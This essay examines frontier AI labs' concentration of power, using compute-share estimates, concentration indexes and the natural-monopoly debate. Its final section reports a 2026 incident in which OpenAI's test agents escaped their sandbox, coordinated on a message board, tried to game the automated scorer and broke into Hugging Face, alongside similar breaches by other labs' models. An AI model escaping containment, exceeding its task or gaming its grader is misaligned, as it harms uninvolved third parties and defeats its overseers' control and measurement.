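# Frontier AI labs as a concentrated source of risk: what is at stake for the public

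## Who the frontier labs are and what the argument says

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day. These frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, write a program or, with access to a computer, work on a task for hours on its own. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, whose current models are called Muse; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. Critics of these companies, and several of the people who run them, argue that too few people are making decisions that affect everyone.

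The group is usually called "Silicon Valley", which is roughly accurate for most of its members. Google and Meta are in the valley. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters just north of it, in San Francisco, and draw on the same investors and engineers. SpaceXAI also has roots in the area, though it does much of its training in Memphis, Tennessee. DeepMind is an exception because it began in London and still has its headquarters there, under a Californian owner. The term also leaves out Mistral, in Paris, and the Chinese labs, including DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Moonshot AI in Beijing. Most of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A decision made in Beijing can therefore lead to a capable model running on a server in Ohio without any Californian company being involved.

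### From training to release

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which computers adjust over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. The lab then trains it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. At this stage the lab decides how much compute (computing power) and what data to use, which abilities to develop, and which requests the model should refuse. Outsiders usually learn of these choices afterwards, if at all.

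Testing and internal use overlap with training. Staff measure what the model can do, try to make it misbehave, and use it for the lab's own coding and research. A model can do harm at this point, before any customer uses it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had added urgency to its work on safeguards at every stage of training.

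The lab then decides when to release the model, to whom, at what price, and with which safeguards, and whether to publish the weights. A lab that hosts its model can keep changing it after release, for all users at once.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how one model went through these stages. OpenAI wrote the policy that sets its danger thresholds, ran the assessment, and concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which roughly means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once its own new requirements were in place. It judged the safeguards good enough for release and chose a small group of testers to get the advanced hacking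 abilities first. Several of these decisions were cautious and slowed OpenAI down. Its account mentions outside testers but does not mention any outside body whose approval it needed.

Labs have made such decisions on their own for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but held back, at real commercial cost, for fear of starting a race. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety when CBS News profiled him in November 2025 in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

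### The four premises

The case against this arrangement rests on four premises.

1. Few organisations can build frontier models.
2. The choices those organisations make change how dangerous and how useful AI becomes.
3. Much of the consequence falls on people outside the labs.
4. Those people have little say in the choices and receive little compensation.

Economists call this kind of harm an external cost because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it and who are not compensated. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river. The owner and his customers agree on a price, but fishermen downstream bear part of the cost, so the owner pollutes more than he would if he had to pay for the damage. A lab whose model breaks into a stranger's computers imposes the same kind of cost. A customer who buys a coding assistant and loses her files to it also has a grievance,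 but her loss is not an external cost because she chose the product and can sue or switch.

Any of the premises can be false while the other three hold, and the remedy changes with the one that fails.

If many organisations could build these models, the external costs would remain, but they would come from many developers, and rules written for five companies would miss most of them. Even Von Thun (2026), who campaigns against monopoly, grants in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks. Wheatley (2026) goes further in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, saying that Chinese open-weight models match the best of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, though that claim depends a good deal on the test.

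A single lab's choices may make little difference, since rivals may be so close behind that holding a model back only delays its equivalent by a few months. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe companies that see the danger of haste but conclude that they cannot slow down because a competitor will not. The labs' choices taken together could still matter a great deal. The danger may also be imaginary. OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called that "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (2026).

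The claim about outsiders fails if the harm falls mostly on paying customers, where contracts and courts can deal with it, or if outsiders gain more from AI than they lose. Extinction fits the claim less neatly because it would also kill the labs' own staff, but they chose to take the risk and share in any gains.

The argument also depends on the premise that the public has little say. Other dangerous industries are concentrated too, but the public tolerates a handful of aircraft makers partly because a regulator can ground their planes. If AI had an equivalent regulator, the first three premises could all be true and the arrangement might still be acceptable. Consumers' buying power is a weaker substitute for such a regulator. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) distinguishes the freedom to choose among the options on a screen from influence over what those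 options are. Philanthropy is even weaker as compensation. Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but outsiders have no claim on it.

### What the public has at stake

The public has four things at stake: safety from harm, access to capability, political power, and a share in the gains. The harms range from a break-in at an uninvolved company to an engineered pathogen. Access concerns whether a hospital, a two-person firm or a water utility's security team may use the best models, and on what terms.

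In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, written in a personal capacity on an OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A state that can automate its police and tax its data centres needs that cooperation much less, so people could lose their bargaining power even if elections continue. He also writes that no firm or oligopoly should control the economy.

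People share in AI's economic gains through wages and ownership. Amodei told CBS that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The Financial Times estimated that the AI investment boom added $550 billion to the fortunes of American technology billionaires in 2025, a figure cited in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026).

These interests conflict. Keeping Astra's hacking capabilities from most users improves safety but reduces access, including for people defending their own networks. Ball describes the failure on each side: a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions, and one where individuals lack broad control over their tools. Altman likewise expects periods when OpenAI will have to give up some "empowerment" for "resilience". Calling a lab's decision good for the public is therefore incomplete without saying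 which interest it served.

### Two traditions behind the argument

One criticism concerns market power. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging company Signal, made it in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, published in MIT Technology Review in December 2023. They argued that, with very few exceptions, start-ups and labs depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing and customers. OpenAI had licensed its models exclusively to Microsoft in return for compute, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. They warned that whoever owned the infrastructure would set the terms for everyone building on it, and that a fault in one widely used system would spread to everything that relied on it. They wanted transparency mandates, legal liability, and a forced separation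 between the layers of the business, so that a company could not use its data centres to win the market for models.

Part of this argument is out of date. It treats the labs of 2023 as dependent on Big Tech, but three years later von Thun lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the Big Tech firms. He also identifies a different source of lock-in. He argues that switching from one language model to another is fairly easy, but that an agent that has learned a person's habits and works through their bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to leave.

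People in the catastrophic-risk tradition worry about the technology itself. They fear a model that helps somebody build a weapon, or one whose makers cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. Altman and Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, as Fortune (2026) recalled. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12 percent, even with efforts to prevent it. But the study defined a catastrophe as anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A single bad hurricane can exceed the damage threshold, so the estimate is little evidence about the risk of extinction. Some prominent researchers reject the worry altogether. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such an outcome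 much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Critics of market power and people who fear a catastrophe both think outsiders are exposed to harms they never chose, but they disagree about how many developers there should be. The critics see new competitors as part of the solution, while those who fear a catastrophe see each one as another possible source of an accident and another reason for the other developers to hurry.

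### What lab leaders say about their own power

In the CBS interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a risk and said a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that chance had played a part in who led these firms. He wants legislation to address this, though in January he wanted it to be light. Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that regulation often backfires and conceded that people who doubt the risks may be right.

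Altman describes the danger in similar words. *Our principles* describes two futures, one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people, and Altman writes that labs should not make the key decisions alone. In a blog post that April, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he compared control of advanced AI to Tolkien's ring and said he wanted "no one to have the ring" (quoted in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*). By August he had also told the podcaster David Senra that people frightened of losing control of AI may trade away liberty for safety, and so bring about the concentration he fears. Wheatley took this as a jab at Amodei.

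Each remedy suits the company proposing it. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objected that Amodei favours the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* set Altman's praise of the democratic process beside OpenAI's lobbying against a California bill on safety standards for frontier labs. Amodei answers that warning people about one's own product is poor marketing. Both men may well be sincere, but a chief executive can easily admit that nobody elected him and still go on deciding. Their statements are therefore better evidence that the labs see the problem than that they will give up control.

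### The consent objection

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, described a bet with an 80 percent chance of utopia and a 20 percent chance that everyone dies. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025, he said that nobody had agreed to let "six people make that decision on behalf of 8 billion people", according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

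Those odds need checking, because in the interview they came from a story, apparently second-hand, about one unnamed co-founder of a leading AI company. Somebody had put the 80/20 gamble to him as a hypothetical, and he had said he would go ahead. The host, Steven Bartlett, had heard almost the same thing from a friend, which may be corroboration or may be another account of the same conversation. A column by Steven Boykey Sidley in the Daily Maverick then quoted a later version, in which Harris said that "the very top AI lab leaders" believe these are the odds and accept them. The story in the interview was only about one man's willingness to take a hypothetical bet, not about what lab leaders as a group believe the odds to be.

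What leaders have said in public is more scattered:

- Musk has put the risk that AI destroys the world as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records a vaguer version from him, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad".
- Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" at an event covered in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That phrase takes in a good deal short of extinction.
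- Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" without giving a number, and said he was optimistic that people would rally to prevent the worst.
- Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher below that level who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has been blunter, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). So Musk's figure is near Harris's, but the other statements do not show a shared belief in a one-in-five chance of extinction.

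The objection does not depend on the number. Axios compared the labs' warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Unlike the public, those passengers could get off the plane. But people rarely consent individually to the risks that other people's technology imposes, and requiring everyone's agreement would let any one person veto a cure for cancer. Democracies usually settle for a legislature or regulator that answers to voters and can permit or forbid a risk. Sidley would like a vote on AI itself, though he admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

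## How concentrated frontier AI is in 2026

Harris's "six people" presumably run the companies that can build the most capable models, and whether six is about right depends on what one counts. A frontier model needs chips, data centres to hold them, money to keep building more, and eventually customers to pay for it all. A different set of companies leads in each of these areas.

### Chips and the companies that own them

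Nvidia, a chip designer, comes closest to dominating a layer by itself. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives 83 percent, but that is Nvidia's share of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2026. Stanford's figure covers the whole stock of computing power, including the chips that Google designs and runs in its own data centres.

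Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, though its American expansion began operating in 2025. A long stoppage in Taiwan would delay nearly every lab at once. But neither TSMC nor Nvidia chooses what a model learns or who may use it. Nvidia also depends on its customers, four or five of which have accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to company disclosures collected by the research institute Epoch AI.

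Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, and their share has been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

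These figures are all reconstructed from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip when the vendor books the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. It counts a chip rented to a lab as the cloud company's.

### A worked example

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

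The best published figures for AI chip holdings are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives rounded figures for the top five owners, based on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

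| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| **Five together** | **14.25** | **71.25%** | **1,239** |

The other 29 percent adds almost nothing to the HHI if thousands of small owners hold it, and about 140 if it sits in blocks as large as Oracle's. So the HHI for owners of AI compute is somewhere between 1,240 and 1,380, well below the 1,800 threshold. Errors in the estimates probably don't change that, since Google's share would have to reach about a third, with its four rivals' shares unchanged, for the HHI to pass 1,800. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 55 percent of AI compute in the table, which casts doubt on Stead and Hobbs's claim that the three control over two-thirds.

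A score under 1,800 offers little reassurance, though, because the companies that own compute and the companies that run frontier labs only partly overlap. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own about 35 percent of the world's AI compute, but none of them runs a leading lab. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent from cloud companies. Google and Meta own compute and run frontier labs, but they also need chips to rank search results, target advertisements and, in Google's case, serve cloud customers.

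Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each lab was using in December 2025: OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. These are middle estimates, and some are very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

If those five labs are treated as the whole market, the HHI is about 2,220, which looks like a highly concentrated industry. But the HHI for five firms can't fall below 2,000, because an equal split gives 5 × 20². If the market is instead all the world's AI compute, the same five labs contribute only about 210 points. The result therefore depends heavily on how the market is defined. A court would also ask which products customers can substitute for one another, and it is unlikely to define the market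 as every AI chip in the world.

The labs' share is growing. Epoch AI thinks the five labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If two companies started with a fifth of the total and kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's stock tripled each year, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent after five. Epoch calls that a naive illustration, and the labs would run short of chips to buy long before the five years were up.

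It is also becoming harder to separate who owns computing from who uses it, because a lab may rent from a competitor. SpaceXAI, which built its own data centres, has agreed to rent all of one and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Google also rents computing to Anthropic.

### Spending, customers and models

The scale of capital spending on AI shuts most of the world's companies out of frontier development. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI expects all AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. This spending buys capacity for many purposes besides frontier models, so it is a poor guide to who has the best model. Meta, for example, is spending heavily but is still trying to catch up.

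Revenue has grown faster than spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put it above $65 billion by August. Annualised revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it is a better guide to how fast revenue is growing than to its size. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, or roughly one person in eight, according to Epoch AI. Most chatbot users can easily open a rival's product, so this figure measures OpenAI's reach more than its hold on users. Without a reliable total for the market, nobody can convert these figures into market shares and calculate the HHI.

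Universities now produce very few notable AI models on their own. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies produced 87 (91.6 percent) and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The underlying list is selected by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so it is not a complete count, and it counts a small research model the same as a flagship. It is good evidence that frontier research has moved into companies, but much weaker evidence that the research is concentrated in a few of them, since the top three produced fewer than half of the models.

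### How quickly others follow

The best argument that frontier AI is not concentrated is that the lead in capability changes often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model. GPT-4 led it for about a year. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

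That is fast turnover among models, but a lab that overtakes its own previous model still holds the lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025. It also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of whether a model can make sense of photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Public tests may understate the gap, because trailing developers can tune their models to questions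 they have already seen.

DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Mistral are a reasonable test of whether outsiders can follow the leading labs. DeepSeek was the first of the three to do so. In late 2024 it described V3, a model far better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best, with a reported training cost of just over $5 million. Its next release, R1, drew wide attention in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, say nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think this changed in the summer of 2026 with two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

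Xiaomi was a phone maker before it built language models, so a company with money from another business can at least enter the field. The French company Mistral is a more discouraging case. Stanford HAI counted only one notable French model in 2025, compared with 50 American and 30 Chinese models. The twenty organisations it lists for that year include DeepSeek, with four models, but neither Mistral nor Xiaomi. The list doesn't cover 2026 releases, so it may understate both companies' standing. Still, most of the outsiders that have stayed within months of the frontier are Chinese, and none of them has led.

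Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its release does not spread the data-centre capacity needed to run a large model for many customers. The hyperscalers rent out open-weight models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economies of scale are the usual explanation for the concentration. Research and training cost the same however many people use the resulting model, so a lab with more customers pays less for them per customer. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute.

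The strict version of this idea is natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Suppose developing a model costs *F* and each use of it costs *c*. One firm serving *Q* uses spends *F* + *cQ*. Two firms that each develop a model and split those uses spend 2*F* + *cQ*. The second firm adds *F* to the total, which matters more the larger *F* is relative to *cQ*. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure, and that governments should consider regulated prices, publicly funded alternatives or democratic governance requirements before the leading firms become too strong to regulate.

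Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had the money and data centres to build on it, but two start-ups still passed it. Prices have also fallen sharply. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model released in August 2025, so the price of o3's level of ability fell at least eightfold.

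The price evidence is good but incomplete. The price per token is not the price per task, because newer models often use more tokens to think a problem through. The hourly price of renting AI chips has also risen by about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is demand for compute from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Goldstein and Salib speculatively put the fixed cost of training GPT-5 at $1 billion. They put the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at about $5 billion, against revenue of more than $10 billion. On these figures, a second firm would raise the industry's total costs from $6 billion to $7 billion, which is wasteful but not a barrier to entry.

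I think this is the weakest part of their case, because a training run is only the last step of the research.

A lab pays for many failed experiments before the training run that produces a product, and scale matters much more if its fixed cost, *F*, includes them than if it covers only that final run. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training and the rest to serving customers, and press reports put its cloud bill that year at $16 billion. If the research and training half is counted as *F*, two such firms sharing the same customers would spend $24 billion to do what one does for $16 billion.

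The essay's second argument, which holds up better against this objection, is that a newcomer need not repeat all the research. Performance follows a power law in training compute, so each further improvement takes a large multiple of the compute behind the last. If a model's error shrank with compute to the power of 0.05, a lab with a tenth of the compute would have only about 12 percent more error. Better methods also halve the compute needed to reach a given level roughly every eight months. The essay's main example is DeepSeek's cost of $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib admit that this figure leaves out DeepSeek's research, but reply that once somebody has done the research, others can copy the result.

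A cost that halves every eight months falls by only about 30 percent in four, so a company four months behind would still have to spend about $700 million to match a $1 billion model. Companies that follow this closely must also be saving money in other ways, by settling for a slightly weaker model, borrowing published methods, or training on a leading model's answers (distillation). A company that depends on distillation needs another company to stay ahead of it. A 12 percent difference in error may be trivial in a chatbot but decisive in a model that searches for security flaws.

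Another concern is network effects, in which a product improves as more people use it. Narechania worried that because users supply training data, the most popular model would keep getting better. Goldstein and Salib answer that progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning in virtual environments that engineers build. That seems right about training data, but it does not address von Thun's point that agents are hard to leave.

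They also argue that a little market power can be useful, because the prospect of profit encourages investment in invention, and that price controls could slow progress. But they deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where market shares are highest, and they judge the industry by price and quality. Competition does little for people who aren't customers, just as having twenty competing factories on a river instead of one doesn't necessarily make the water cleaner.

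### What a lead of months is worth

A four-month lead hardly matters to someone buying a coding assistant, but it could matter much more if AI speeds up AI research, because the lab with the best model would then also have the best help with its research. Stead and Hobbs list this among the ways power could concentrate. They write that a lab's lead might reinforce itself gradually, or widen suddenly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

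Suppose a follower is four months behind, and AI then triples the pace of research at the leading lab but nowhere else. A year later, the gap would be 28 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower's research also triples, the gap stays at four months of old-pace progress, which the follower can cover in under six weeks. The argument therefore depends on whether the acceleration stays inside one company. Followers can use their own models for research, which would help spread the acceleration. But a lab with more chips can run more automated researchers, and Chinese companies start with about a twentieth of the world's stock.

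The record so far does not look like a runaway lead. A gap that widens slightly between October and May could also arise by chance. However, the index can only score models that outsiders can test, and a lab may use a stronger model internally for months, so the public figures would be late to show a runaway lead if one opened up.

### Capability, infrastructure and decisions

These measures support different versions of the first premise. A handful of American companies have the most capable models, but the lead changes often and others catch up within months. Even fewer companies control the tightest bottlenecks in infrastructure, and the hyperscalers' share has been rising. The companies that develop a model may not control the infrastructure it runs on. For example, a Chinese lab can give away a model that most people then run on American clouds.

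Each lab has full control over its own model's training, safeguards and release, whether it has a tenth of the customers or half of them. Marciniak, of the University of Gdańsk, uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's terms and technical choices set conditions that other people must live with and can hardly negotiate. He sees the greatest danger where a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions effectively reviewed.

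Competition makes it easier for customers, at least, to replace a provider, but it has done little to reduce opacity. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models withheld their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models. Having more labs would not by itself give outsiders a way to have a lab's decision reviewed.

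## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: harm to people outside the labs

Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to break into its servers in July 2026. It had not built the agents or agreed to be a target, and it did not know whose they were when it announced the break-in. The case is therefore close to the example of the factory and the river. It is also unusually well documented, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside investigator have all published accounts.

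OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work for ordinary customers, because a model's refusal to do a task reveals little about whether it could. A closed test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

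### From the first warnings to the disclosure

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and cyber tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents in supposedly separate runs were exchanging messages. This account comes from OpenAI's own incident report of 26 August, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

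On 8 July agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process its datasets, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

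METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined even after noting that the attack was outside their assigned task.

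The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, locking away the answers would not have removed the main motive. OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

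Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents and said the company had told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged separate activity on its own network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended.

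### The other intrusions of 2026

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar cases, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the cases dated back to April and came from misconfigured tests. In Australia, agents entered the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

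| Who was affected | When agents got in | When the lab knew | When the lab's account reached the victim or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim on 20 July, public on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September at the latest | Government on 10 September |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | From April | Second half of July | Public on 30 July |

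The Australian government received notice 84 days after the intrusion, and Hugging Face received it after nine. A victim that does not know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or check what the intruder took. Hugging Face did know about the intrusion, but for four days after disclosing it, the company did not know whether it faced a criminal, a government or somebody's experiment.

American data-breach laws do little about this kind of delay. They mostly require the organisation that held the data, which is the victim of the break-in, to warn the people whose data leaked. The laws were written for thieves, who can't be expected to report their own break-ins. A lab, by contrast, has a legal department, keeps logs and can contact the organisation it broke into.

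California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents when he sued OpenAI in November, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's count may include events much smaller than a three-day break-in, so it is better evidence of a recurring problem than of 80 comparable attacks.

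### When several labs share a supplier

Meta had one case and Google had three. All four involved Irregular, a security firm that labs hire to test what their models can do. Labs use such contractors because few people can build a realistic hacking test, and because an outsider has less reason than the lab to judge the model favorably.

Sharing a contractor can make labs more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose four labs each build their own test environment, and each environment has a 5 percent chance of a serious hole. If the holes are independent, the chance that at least one lab has a hole is about 19 percent, and the chance that all four do is about one in 160,000. Now suppose all four use one contractor's environment, which also has a 5 percent chance of a serious hole. The chance that at least one lab has a hole falls to 5 percent, but any hole affects all four.

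The expected number of failures is the same in both arrangements, at 0.2. With a shared supplier, the failures tend to happen together, which is worse if the combined harm is more than a society can handle at once. It is also less reassuring when several labs test their models and find nothing wrong, since all the tests may have the same blind spot. But one repair fixes the problem everywhere, and a contractor that sees a failure at one client can warn the rest.

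Irregular's presence at two labs doesn't prove that its work caused the intrusions. If most labs hire the same few firms, those firms will be linked to several incidents even when they did nothing wrong. The Hugging Face attack also shows that a lab can fail this way while running a test on its own machines. Even in that test, OpenAI depended on outside products that other labs may use. Outsiders wrote ExploitGym, with its impossible tasks, and the internal service that the agents took over was a commercial product with flaws its maker hadn't known about.

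### What OpenAI gained and who paid

The test measured how dangerous OpenAI's models were, which the company needed to know before deciding on safeguards. The public also has an interest in such tests, because a lab that skipped them could release a dangerous model without realising it. The harm to people outside the company was therefore not purely the result of recklessness in pursuit of profit, although the same knowledge also helps OpenAI build and sell better models.

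The harm outside OpenAI is hard to measure in money. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and had its engineers work around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. If 100,000 people each spent ten minutes on that, they would have lost almost 17,000 hours in total, but none of them would have lost enough to justify legal action. The agents also stored files in an account at another storage service and took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal said its own platform was unaffected.

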